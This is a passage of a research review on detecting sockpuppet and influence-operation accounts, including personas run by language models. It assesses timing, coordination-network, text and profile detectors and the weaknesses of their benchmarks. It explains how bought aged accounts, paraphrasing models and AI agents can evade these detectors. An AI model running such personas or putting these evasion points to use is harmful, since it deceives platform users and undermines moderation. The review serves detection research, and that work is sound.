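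Most of the models' performance came from the hour of the day, which alone gave an AUC of up to 0.92 because the Russian accounts posted mainly during Moscow office hours. The ordinary users whom the models wrongly flagged were typically four times as active on weekdays as at weekends, so people who post from a desk job are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged.

Schneider and colleagues explain the timing differently. On Reddit, the agency's accounts were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is morning on the US East Coast and mid-afternoon in Moscow. They think the trolls were trying to reach Americans early in the day, while Tian and Rizoiu attribute the timing to the staff's working hours. Both could be true. An operator who chose those hours to reach an audience might keep them after automating the work, but if they only reflect when the staff were in the office, automation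 could remove the signal.

Posting hours can also reveal a change within one account. In Twitter's data on Chinese campaigns, Tian and Rizoiu measured how much of each account's activity fell in its six busiest hours of the day. The share rose from 55% in the period up to 2017 to 99% in 2019. Some of the rise came from new accounts with tighter schedules, but among 209 accounts active in both 2017 and 2019, the median increase was about 11 percentage points. The increase remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of posts from each year. It fits the shift towards Beijing office hours that ChinaTalk saw in the Hong Kong accounts, though new staff, tools or instructions could each explain it.

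### Mixing an old owner's behaviour with a new one's

Schneider and colleagues came closest to testing detection on reawakened accounts. They simulated hijacked accounts by generating the first part of each history from an ordinary user's behaviour and the rest from a troll's. When the ordinary part made up 10% of the history, the behavioural model had an F1 of 90.1% and the text model 88.1%. At 50%, the scores fell to 86.1% and 86.6%, and the behavioural model's results varied much more.

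A long genuine past partly hides a troll because this detector averages over the account's whole history. If a buyer keeps the old posts, they dilute the new behaviour but may not fit the new persona. Deleting them removes the contradiction but also the dilution, and the platform can see the deletion.

The 91.4% score from three actions doesn't carry over to reawakened accounts either, because an old account's first three actions came from its original owner. A platform could instead treat the first few actions after a long silence as if they came from a new user. This seems promising, but Schneider and colleagues did not test it, and a genuine user who comes back after years may not behave like a new one.

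### When software also chooses the timing

An AI agent that runs a whole account can affect when the account is active and whether it replies, while a model that only writes the posts affects neither. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence of what agents do by default.

Posting at regular intervals is an obvious sign of automation. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) notes that OpenClaw, a common program for running agents, triggers posts every 30 minutes unless its user changes the setting, while people post in irregular bursts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this difference to estimate which of 9,838 Moltbook accounts were acting on their own. It divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap, treating a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Only about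 15% of the accounts were below 0.5.

But irregular timing doesn't prove that a person is involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents on Moltbook that were still posting, and 99 of them had irregular gaps. Their speed was a clearer sign of automation. The median gap was under four minutes, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. However, agents on Moltbook don't need to pass as human, so they are a poor guide to personas designed to deceive.

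Language models don't seem to reproduce human schedules without help. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulated an email network in which agents decided when to check their mail next. The agents were too responsive, and their daily rhythm didn't match that of real users. Timing based on records of real activity came closer, so the weakness seems to lie in how people set up the agents, and an operator could probably correct it.

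No one has yet shown how well the detectors in this section would work against such an operator. Schneider and colleagues replaced a random share of the recorded actions with others, and F1 stayed above 80% even when they replaced half. But random errors are much easier to handle than an opponent who deliberately copies ordinary users. Tian and Rizoiu leave deliberate changes in timing to future work.

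### What a silent account leaves to measure

These detectors all need activity, so they can't identify a dormant account before someone uses it. Ariyarathne and colleagues required at least 20 tweets for bot detection, and Ezzeddine and colleagues required ten actions and ten reactions from other users. Schneider and colleagues found no activity for 797 of the 944 suspicious accounts that Reddit named, and too little to use for another 48. Some of the 797 may have had posts that could no longer be retrieved, but outside researchers had nothing to score. Until a dormant account becomes active, a platform has to rely on registration details, logins and links to other accounts.

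The gap in a reawakened account's history is harder to disguise than the behaviour that follows it. The platform dates each post, so an operator in 2026 can't add posts from 2018. The operator can delete old posts, but that makes the visible gap longer. The platform can tell whether an account was silent or had its posts deleted, but outsiders often can't, as with the Doppelganger accounts from 2011.

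Operators can use language models to keep new gaps from forming in an account's posting history, but not to fill existing ones. A detector that looks for long silences may therefore work on old dormant accounts for years and still miss accounts that operators are preparing now.

This method could also flag innocent people. Real users lose interest or forget their passwords and come back years later, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

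## Detecting accounts by their links to one another

An account that belongs to a campaign can look harmless on its own. One person may retweet an obscure newspaper column for many reasons, but ten accounts that retweet the same six obscure columns in a week are probably working together. Researchers look for such groups by building a coordination network, in which a link between two accounts means that they behave more alike than independent users normally would. They can do this without examples of known trolls or knowing whether a person or a language model writes the posts.

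### Building a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of the procedure from the first section. The procedure links accounts that shared the same items, gives more weight to rare items, and keeps only the strongest links. A small example with retweets shows how the scoring works.

Suppose the fake Ohio nurse is one of 1,000 accounts in a data set, and we compare it with four others. A simple weight for each post is:

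weight = log₁₀(accounts in the data set ÷ accounts that retweeted the post)

A post that 100 accounts retweeted, such as a storm video or a football clip, gets a weight of 1, while one that only ten accounts retweeted gets a weight of 2.

| Account | Storm video (1) | Football clip (1) | Column on the governor (2) | Column on the election (2) | Another rare post (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
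| Veteran | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Teacher | – | – | Yes | Yes | Recipe |
| Football fan | Yes | Yes | – | – | Gardening tip |
| Student | Yes | Yes | – | – | Chess puzzle |

The nurse and the veteran have two posts in common, as do the football fan and the student, but the first pair has a much higher cosine similarity. For the nurse and the veteran, the products of the shared weights add up to 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. Each account's weight vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.89. For the fan and the student it is only (1 + 1) ÷ (√6 × √6) = 0.33, because many other people retweeted the posts they have in common, which gives those posts less weight. The teacher scores 0.77 with both the nurse and the veteran, and no other pair scores above 0.14.

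A cut-off of 0.5 leaves three links, which join the nurse, the veteran and the teacher into one cluster. An investigator still has to find out whether these accounts are sockpuppets, because three real readers of the same local columnist would produce the same numbers.

This calculation doesn't use the registration date, so an old account's age doesn't directly protect it, but its old posts can still hide it. If the nurse's account still had the student's years-old retweets of 20 rare cycling posts, its similarity to the veteran would fall from 0.89 to 0.28, below the cut-off. Comparing only recent weeks avoids this problem, but a revived account may then have too little activity to compare. In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, which would exclude all five accounts in this example.

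They tried the method on five kinds of shared behaviour on Twitter.

| What the accounts shared | Subject | Minimum activity | What the clusters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Any | Ten entries in a log of bot checks | Name squatters, a suspected fundraising scam |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Five tweets with images | One group for the protests, two against |
| Hashtags in the same order | 2018 US midterms | Five tweets and five hashtags in a day | Gun-control messages, casino promotion |
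| Retweets | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | Ten retweets | One group for the White Helmets, one against |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Eight tweets | Suspected price manipulation, spam, advertising |

In two of the three cases the researchers could check, a bot detector scored most of the coordinated accounts as human-like, so a search for automation would have missed them.

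The username study describes the behavior closest to repurposing, although it involved moving an identity between accounts rather than giving one account a new identity. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same username within five days. The username had been in the news in 2015 over an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona alive and avoid suspension. Twitter had banned the username by the time of the study, but 21 of the 23 accounts were still active.

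The choice of cut-off matters a lot. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% or 1% of links in three of the studies to avoid accusing innocent users. They checked samples by hand, but couldn't measure how many coordinated accounts they missed because nobody had a complete list. *Unmasking the web of deceit*, which uses 49 million tweets from six countries, reports that the usual ways of filtering these networks don't consistently identify the accounts behind a campaign.

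### Finding a few hundred accounts among hundreds of thousands

A realistic test needs far more ordinary accounts than hostile ones. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) mixed accounts from five campaigns that Twitter had disclosed into much larger collections of tweets on the same topics. Hostile accounts made up 0.05% to 0.3% of each collection.

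The method combines what accounts talk about with five weak warning signs: no profile description, fewer than 100 tweets, text that several accounts repeat, an unusual posting app, and more than 100 tweets a day. It selects 40 hashtags that are unusually popular among accounts with warning signs. A statistical model then sorts the accounts into one large group, which the method treats as ordinary, and a few small groups with their own combinations of hashtags and warning signs. The model does not use information about which accounts Twitter had disclosed.

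The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the detector's average precision as its threshold is lowered until it flags every hostile account. Random guessing would score the share of accounts that are hostile.

| Topic and source of the campaign | Hostile share | Warning signs only | Hashtags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2021 (China) | 0.30% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
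| Hong Kong, 2020 (China) | 0.21% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Trump and Biden, 2020 (Iran) | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 (Russia) | 0.17% | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The combination works much better than either part, which is good evidence for using several signals at once. But the results range from excellent to poor. A score of 0.13 is 76 times better than chance, but a reviewer would still have to check many innocent accounts. The lowest score was for the Internet Research Agency, whose accounts were rarely identifiable by the five warning signs.

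Bought accounts would weaken this method further. An aged account with a biography and a few thousand old tweets lacks two of the warning signs, and writing posts with a language model removes the repeated text. Smith and colleagues designed the method so that analysts can substitute other signs, but nobody has published results for a set of signs chosen for aged accounts. The tests may also have been easier than live detection, because the researchers collected the 2016 Black Lives Matter tweets in 2023, after much of the ordinary spam had probably disappeared.

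### What ALETHEIA's 96.6% measures

Saeed, King and Huang (2025), in *ALETHEIA*, report much higher scores. Their system uses a graph neural network, which represents each account partly by the accounts it interacts with. It identified Russian trolls on Reddit with an F1 of 94.4% from the network of interactions alone and 96.4% with the text of the posts added. An earlier method based on interactions scored 92.7%.

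The researchers trained the model on 80% of the accounts and tested it on the other 20%, all from the same campaign. They built the Reddit network by starting from the known trolls and adding users who had replied to them or reposted the same titles. As with the behaviour-change detector's results for state-backed campaigns, this shows only that the model can help find the rest of a partly exposed network.

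The results for five Twitter campaigns, with an average F1 of 97.9%, have a more serious weakness. Twitter's releases contain only the trolls' posts, so every recorded reply, retweet or mention comes from a troll, and ordinary users appear only as targets. A model that counts incoming and outgoing links could separate the two groups based only on which accounts have outgoing links. That would not work on a live platform, where ordinary users also reply, retweet and mention others.

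The 96.6% in the study's headline is the average AUC for a different task, predicting whom trolls will interact with next. Saeed and colleagues split each campaign by time, training on the first 80% of the weekly snapshots and testing on the last 10%. They didn't hold out any campaign, and the same accounts could appear in both periods. The troll accounts were already identified, and the model had to rank real future interactions above randomly chosen pairs of accounts, most of which would have no reason to interact.

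The average AUC for links between two trolls was about 0.92 across the Twitter campaigns. This is useful to a platform that wants to warn the people a network's accounts will approach next, but only once the platform has found the network.

### Which links a language model removes

Copied text is the easiest link for a language model to remove, because the model can phrase the same claim differently for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured the effect by adding fake channels to real data from Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. The real data came from 195 channels that posted about the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote the posts of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels, which existed only in the researchers' files. Each fake channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and usually four that pushed an invented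 story.

| Signal | AUC when the campaign shows it | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared web links | 1.00 | About chance |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

Only the first of these failures requires a language model. Operators could always leave out a web link or spread their posts over several hours. Coordinated timing is therefore not an inherently lasting signal, but some campaigns can't easily avoid it, because an operator who wants a topic to trend needs many posts at once.

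Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better than comparing their words. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, even across English and Russian. It found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day, with an AUC of 1.00. When each channel pushed a vague story only once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for simple rewording and 0.87 for posts written in each channel's own voice. But on average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The fake channels made up about 5% of the total, many times the share in the Twitter tests, so detection would probably be even harder on a real platform.

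A language model can vary hashtags as well as wording, unless the campaign exists to promote a particular hashtag. Pacheco and colleagues expected in 2020 that operators would use language models to paraphrase posts, and proposed hashtags as a signal that would still work. In the tests on the fox8 botnet, shared retweets were a far better signal than shared hashtags.

Shared retweets are harder to disguise because campaigns often depend on them. To make one post look popular, an operator needs many accounts to amplify it. Accounts that gang up on a target have the same problem, because their replies have to appear under the same person's posts, however varied the replies are. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, found that such attacks on Twitter mainly hit journalists, news media, officials and politicians. One of their classifiers recognised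 tweets under attack with an AUC of 0.88, and another recognised the attacking accounts among the repliers with an AUC of 0.97.

### Whether AI agents coordinate in visible ways

A model that runs the accounts also chooses whom they follow and what they share. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones, all driven by language models. The campaign agents were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but not how to coordinate. One version gave them only the goal, another also identified their teammates, and in a third they met regularly to agree on a strategy.

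| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Agreed strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to fellow campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in the meaning of their own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Even campaign agents that didn't know who their teammates were re-shared one another's posts far more than chance would predict, probably because they were all looking for posts that supported the same candidate. If they had re-shared posts from random accounts, about 18% would have come from teammates. Agents also followed and replied to their teammates more when they knew who they were.

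This suggests that handing a campaign to AI agents doesn't remove the links between accounts, and may add some. But nobody told these agents to avoid attention, and an operator might tell them to. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but didn't test whether a detector could find the agents in a realistic crowd, where they would make up far less than a fifth of the accounts. The ordinary users were also simulated, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.28 may differ among real people.

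Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offers a larger sample from outside the laboratory. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for duplicate posts, matching activity times, numbered names and agents that replied to themselves, and found at least one of these signs in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). Replying to itself doesn't link an agent to any other account, so the figure is only a rough measure of linked accounts. Some cases are much clearer. One pair of agents was active in 61 of the same 64 ten-minute periods, and 136 agent names posted an identical command to create a digital token, 2,411 times in total.

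Heavy activity can create false links. *MoltGraph* (2026), a data set for studying coordinated agents, lists three pairs of agents that had each commented on at least 100 of the same posts. One agent, Subtext, is in all three pairs, and the other three agents have different owners. An agent that comments almost everywhere will overlap with many others by chance, so analysts adjust for each account's activity.

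### Evidence that mostly stays with the platform

Changing what accounts post is cheaper than giving each one its own phone number, device and internet connection, so infrastructure signals should hold up better against language models than most links outsiders can see. There is little public evidence on this because platforms keep the data private. It contains personal information, and publishing it would also show operators what to change.

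Most of the examples in earlier sections became public because a company cooperated with researchers or a government brought a case. They show that shared infrastructure can expose a network, but not how often platforms find fake accounts this way today, or how often they wrongly link people who share a household, an office or a mobile network.

Outsiders once had a useful substitute in the name of the posting app, which was attached to each tweet. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared these names across 19 state-backed campaigns. On average, 30% of a campaign's messages came from scheduling services, which many legitimate businesses also use. Imitation apps were more revealing. One, named "Twitter for Android" with an extra space, posted 106,636 of the campaigns' tweets. A 1% sample of all tweets from 2022 contained only two messages from any of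 the imitations the paper listed.

They trained a classifier on one campaign at a time, using app names, retweets and other habits, and tested it on the rest. This separates training and test data much better than ALETHEIA did. The classifier found up to 94% of the accounts in the campaigns it hadn't been trained on, though that figure is its best result and not a typical one. The researchers then examined 2,696 more accounts that used imitation apps and identified 116 as possibly state-backed.

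Campaigns from different countries sometimes used the same unusual apps at around the same time. The study treats this as a possible sign that states were cooperating, but the states may have bought software from the same supplier. Outsiders can no longer check, because X has stopped showing which app posted a tweet.

Bulk registration also leaves traces, some of them public. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 6,823 of 22,020 agents (31%) belonged to groups of three or more whose names differed only by a number or an ending such as "bot". Almost 31% of the X accounts that owned agents had no followers, which suggests that people had opened many of them just for Moltbook. Neither figure proves that one operator was behind a group. For example, the 125 agents with a name based on "Gpt" could easily belong to 125 people who each chose an obvious name.

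An aged account opened by a real person shows no such pattern, but its new operator still has to log in. If the same person runs the nurse, the veteran and the teacher from one office, the platform may see three seemingly unrelated accounts log in from the same address or device. That would be strong evidence of a shared operator, especially if all three accounts had been silent for years, but the platform would have to rule out innocent explanations such as a shared VPN.

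X's country labels give outsiders a small part of this information. They are most useful when they contradict the persona, as when the label places the Ohio nurse in another country. They are weak evidence of coordination, because millions of accounts can share the same country. Labels can also be wrong because of VPNs or labelling errors, so a mismatch is only a reason to look closer, and a match doesn't show that an account is genuine.

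### Real activists and lone personas

Political movements organise openly, repeat slogans and share one another's posts, so they can look like a campaign of fake accounts. Pacheco and colleagues found that the largest cluster of accounts with matching hashtags on one day had 404 members, all posting through an app that tweeted at President Trump about deaths from gun violence. The app made their posts nearly identical, but that doesn't mean its users were fake. Malkamäki and colleagues suggest asking whether the participants disclose what they are doing. They add that hiding one's name can be legitimate, for example under a repressive government, and that anonymity differs from pretending to be someone else.

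These mistakes may affect some groups more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis lowered the threshold enough to catch 80% of their quietest campaign, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of channels with an alternative view of geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The rates probably differ because some channels mostly pass on reports from the same sources, so their posts resemble one another even though the channels aren't secretly coordinating.

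Coordination detectors work only by comparing accounts, so they can miss a carefully run sockpuppet that works alone. A small group is also harder to find than a large one if the detector relies on similar wording. In the Telegram test, this method's AUC fell to 0.63 when the campaign had only five channels.

A lone persona must build an audience without teammates to share its posts. Buying followers or likes would link it to known bots, as in the NATO centre's test. If the operator is patient and buys nothing, the persona will not show up in a coordination network, whatever its age and whoever writes its posts.

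## Controlled tests of detectors against model-written personas

When a sockpuppet works alone, a detector can examine only its posts, profile and habits. In a controlled test, unlike in a takedown, researchers usually create the fake posts or accounts themselves, so they can count every miss and false alarm. Most detectors of machine-written text did badly in these tests. Some detectors that used profiles or links scored far better, partly because of flaws in the test data.

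### Machine-written posts

Many text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, but the difference at any one word is small and noisy, so the detector averages over the whole text. If each word were an independent measurement, the random error in this average would shrink with the square root of the number of words, so it would be about 5.5 times as large for a 30-word post as for a 900-word essay (√(900 ÷ 30) ≈ 5.5). *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of posts about disasters, warns that clues that work on essays or news may be weak or reversed in short posts.

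Detectors also transfer poorly between platforms and languages. *CrisisFake* describes an earlier test collection, MultiSocial, which covers 22 languages and five platforms because older collections mostly contained long English prose. A detector's results on MultiSocial depended partly on which platform its training posts came from. *When Detection Fails* (2025), which covers only English, reports that posts are harder to detect when the model that wrote them has had extra training on people's social media posts.

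In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to sockpuppetry. They collected messages from 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and had a language model describe each user from their earlier posts. Two other models then wrote replies in that user's name at points in a discussion where the user had replied. The researchers asked for replies about as long as the originals, which averaged 156 characters.

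The table shows how well detectors separated single machine-written posts from human ones. The last column uses posts from fox8, a real botnet that used ChatGPT.

| Detector | AUC on imitated users | AUC on fox8 |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors that had not seen the new data | 0.60–0.70 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Classifier trained on the new data, using linguistic features | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Three neural networks trained on the new data | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 |

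The neural networks scored 0.96 or more on users they had not seen before, but the same two language models had written all the fake posts. On fox8, the model, the platform and the subjects were all different, so the table can't show which change lowered the scores. The networks may also have learned side effects of the study's method, such as links being much more common in the real messages than in the generated ones. A sockpuppet promoting a website would post links too.

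The researchers downloaded the Telegram messages in April 2025, so some of those labelled "human" may have been written with AI. The Reddit posts avoid this problem because they end in October 2018, before chatbots could write them. *When Detection Fails* points out that anyone who wants to collect machine-written posts from a real platform must first be able to recognise them.

Trokhymovych and colleagues also average the scores of all of a user's messages, which lets a platform judge an account on more text than a single post. This should help most against personas that post often and least against those that have just started posting.

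### Why AI writing doesn't prove deceit

Even a perfect text detector would establish only which tool someone used, and a person may use a chatbot to translate a post or correct its grammar. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found a substantial increase in AI-generated text on social media since 2022. *CrisisFake* includes posts that people and AI wrote together, which neither "human" nor "machine" describes well.

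Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are sockpuppets that all write with a language model. If 1,000 ordinary users also write with one, a detector that perfectly identifies model-written text will flag 1,100 accounts, and about 9% of them will be sockpuppets. It would not flag a sockpuppet whose operator writes the posts by hand. It may find both human and model-written text on a repurposed account. For example, a person wrote the old cycling posts on the Ohio nurse account.

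A mixture of human and AI writing in one account's history could be more informative than the AI writing itself. If an account's posts read like a person's for years and like a language model's after a name change, its writing style and its name changed together. But many ordinary users also started using chatbots after 2022, so the change in writing is useful only alongside other evidence.

### BotSim and its simulated Reddit

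A whole account gives a detector more evidence than a single post. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) created 1,000 GPT-4o-mini bots and placed them in a copy of six Reddit news forums. The copy also contained posts and comments that 1,907 real users wrote from June 2023 to June 2024. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and about US politics, while discussing other news as cover. They posted only inside the simulation.

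Qiao and colleagues gave the bots human-looking profiles and activity levels based on statistics from real users. The model wrote the bots' posts and decided what to reply to. The researchers then tested 11 detectors on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, and on older collections of real Twitter accounts. The table compares the detectors' accuracy, the share of accounts they labelled correctly, on BotSim-24 and two of the older collections.

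| Evidence used | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity data (4 detectors) | 80–86% | 69–76% | 71–78% |
| Text (1 detector) | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| Text and profile (1 detector) | 85% | 73% | 68% |
| Links between accounts (5 detectors) | 77–87% | 77–80% | 73–90% |

About 66% of the accounts in BotSim-24 are human, so a detector that labeled every account human would beat the text detector and nearly match the one that combined text with profile data. The best link-based detector scored higher on BotSim-24 (89.9%) than on TwiBot-20 (86.8%), so the results don't support a general claim that model-driven bots are harder to detect.

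In *BotSim*, Qiao and colleagues split each collection into training and test accounts, so every detector had seen labelled BotSim bots before the test. The study therefore didn't test whether detectors trained on older data lose accuracy on a model-driven botnet, although Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe it as showing that they do. A detector trained only on older bots would probably do worse. Yang and Menczer tried one such detector, Botometer, on fox8, and it did poorly. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT's release.

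The design of the test explains the good results for links. The real users' activity was a recording, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot, and a detector could learn to look for accounts that humans ignored. To test this, Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links at random, so that some people appeared to answer bots. Accuracy first fell and then recovered as they reversed more links. The pattern is somewhat realistic, since links from humans to bots made up between 0% and 15% of the total in their samples from three real collections. But a persona that got people to reply to it would no longer show this pattern.

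*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of simulated botnets, including BotSim. Most accounts in these botnets have few or no connections to the rest of the network, whereas nearly all users of a real platform are connected through a chain of other users. When Bu and colleagues built a botnet with more human-like connections, detectors that rely on links were much worse at identifying it. The advantage of using links in BotSim may therefore result more from how that simulation was built than from how model-driven accounts behave in general.

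### What TRACE-Bot learned from profiles

*TRACE-Bot*, published in April 2026, reports some of the highest scores for model-driven accounts. It combines three groups of features:

- **Profile data.** These include the name, biography, location, creation date, follower counts, verification and privacy settings.
- **Interaction data.** The detector compresses the string of posts, retweets and replies, because a repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one.
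- **Post data.** Two detectors of machine-written text score every post, and *TRACE-Bot* uses the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of high scores.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, processes the text in the profile, and a small neural network processes the numbers. The researchers trained and tested the system separately on a collection of the 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 human accounts, and on BotSim-24. Accuracy was 98.46% on the fox8 collection and 97.50% on BotSim-24. The published fox8 scores correspond to missing 3 of 228 bots and wrongly flagging 4 of 228 humans.

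The researchers also removed one or two groups of features at a time, to see how much each contributed.

| Features used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Without profile data | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Without interaction data | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Without post data | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Interaction data only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
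| Post data only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using the profile alone worked as well as the full system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. Without the scores for machine-written text, the system classified only two fewer of the 456 fox8 test accounts correctly, and its accuracy on BotSim-24 improved. This fits the results of Trokhymovych and colleagues, who tested one of the same two text detectors on single fox8 posts and got an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

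Profiles may have worked so well because of how the datasets were built. The human accounts in the fox8 test come from older collections than the bots, so any account created after 2019 must be a bot, and the creation date is one of the profile features. In BotSim-24, a language model helped produce every bot's profile, which could leave similar traces in all of them. *TRACE-Bot* doesn't report which profile features mattered most, so neither explanation is certain.

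Under either explanation, the scores would be a poor measure of how well the detectors work on aged accounts. A detector that relies on recent dates or invented profiles would find little evidence in the Ohio nurse account if its new owner used a language model only for the biography.

Results for the same detector also vary between laboratories. Qiao and colleagues got their 89.9% on BotSim-24 with BotRGCN, a link-based detector, but three versions of it scored only 57% to 69% on the same collection in the *TRACE-Bot* comparison. How a team prepares the data and chooses the inputs can apparently matter more than which detector it uses. *TRACE-Bot* also lists about 1,900 bots and 1,000 humans in BotSim-24, the reverse of the original numbers. If the labels were swapped, accuracy would be the same, but the published precision and recall would measure how well the system finds humans rather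 than bots.

### Language models as detectors

A platform could also ask a language model to judge an account. Qiao and colleagues tested four models this way, giving them the accounts' text and zero, two or five labelled examples.

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 42.6% | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
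| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.2% | 59.8% | 70.8% |

Only GPT-4 Turbo with five examples beat 66%, the accuracy a detector would get across BotSim-24 by calling every account human. Its accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points between no examples and five, so models that did very poorly without examples may only have needed to be told what to look for. All four models are now old, and newer ones might do considerably better. The people Qiao and colleagues asked to judge the accounts also struggled.

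Trokhymovych and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5 nano, less directly. They adapted an existing method, having the model correct a post's grammar and measuring how much the post changed, since machine-written text usually needs fewer corrections. The AUC was 0.65 on imitated users and 0.59 on fox8. Posts by people who write carefully would also need few corrections, and posts by a model imitating a careless writer might need many.

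Neither study gives a cost per account. Trokhymovych and colleagues chose GPT-5 nano partly because it was cheap, which suggests that cost matters even in an experiment. Their method runs a model on every post, so a platform would probably want to select accounts with a cheaper test first.

### A simulated Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis added fake channels to real Telegram data in one *TeleTwin* experiment. In a second, published in October 2026, they simulated the ordinary channels too, so that these channels could respond to the campaign, unlike the recorded users in BotSim.

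The researchers based the simulation on 1.07 million messages that 195 channels posted between March and August 2025. They used the messages from March to May to set it up and the rest to test it. A language model ran 100 of the channels. For each, it received the channel's description, eight of its real posts as examples of style, and a selection of recent messages from other channels. Another 20 channels, mostly state media and officials, replayed their real messages.

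The real channels' habits determined how often each simulated one posted:

expected messages in an hour = messages per active day × share of days active × share of messages at that hour

For example, a channel that posts 20 messages on an active day, is active on 90% of days and sends 10% of its messages between 6 and 7 p.m. has an expected 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 messages in that hour. When the researchers let the model decide how often channels forwarded messages, small changes in its instructions moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, while the real share was about 10%. They took the rate from the data instead and used the model to select what to forward.

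Simulated posting tracked the news fairly well. Between June and August, the daily number of simulated posts about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simpler statistical model that posted more whenever the official channels did. But on 13 June, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, real posts about the conflicts rose to 10.6 times their recent level, while simulated posts rose to only 2.2 times theirs. The conflicts also took up 52% of the simulated channels' messages, compared with 27% of the real channels' messages.

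Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added ten fake channels and tested five detectors on them, which looked for identical text, shared links, simultaneous posting, similar wording and similar meaning. None of them worked. The AUC for similar meaning fell from 1.00 in the real data to about 0.6, and similar wording did no better. The other three were at or below chance. The meaning detector had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels to catch 80% of the fake ones.

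The main reason is that the simulated channels were too similar. They all reacted to the same official messages, and the same model wrote their posts. On the researchers' measure of semantic similarity, a typical simulated channel scored about 40 times as high as a real one, so even the ordinary channels looked like a campaign. The fake channels also published about 45 cover posts a day, up from ten in the first experiment, which further diluted the story they were pushing.

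This failure is therefore weak evidence about Telegram today. Antonakaki and Ioannidis see it as a warning about the future, because real posts may also become more alike as more people write with AI. If that happens, sockpuppets would be harder to find, even for detectors that don't depend on who or what wrote a post.

The simulation also produced a kind of false alarm that recorded data can't produce. In some runs, ordinary channels could see the fake channels' posts, and between 10 and 15 of them repeated the invented story in their own words. The detector then flagged many of these channels along with the campaign, so a real platform that acted on such flags would punish people because a sockpuppet had persuaded them.

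### Small tests on real platforms

Researchers rarely release model-driven personas on real platforms, partly for ethical reasons. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did so on a small scale as part of the NATO centre's purchase of fake engagement. One of their AI personas posted on all seven platforms without human help once the researchers had set it up. GPT-4o wrote the text, other AI tools made the pictures and videos, and software published them.

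The study shows that a small team can automate a persona across platforms with commercial tools. It can't show how often platforms catch such personas, because the researchers had only 28 accounts of their own, four per platform, and didn't compare the survival of AI-run accounts with that of accounts run by hand.

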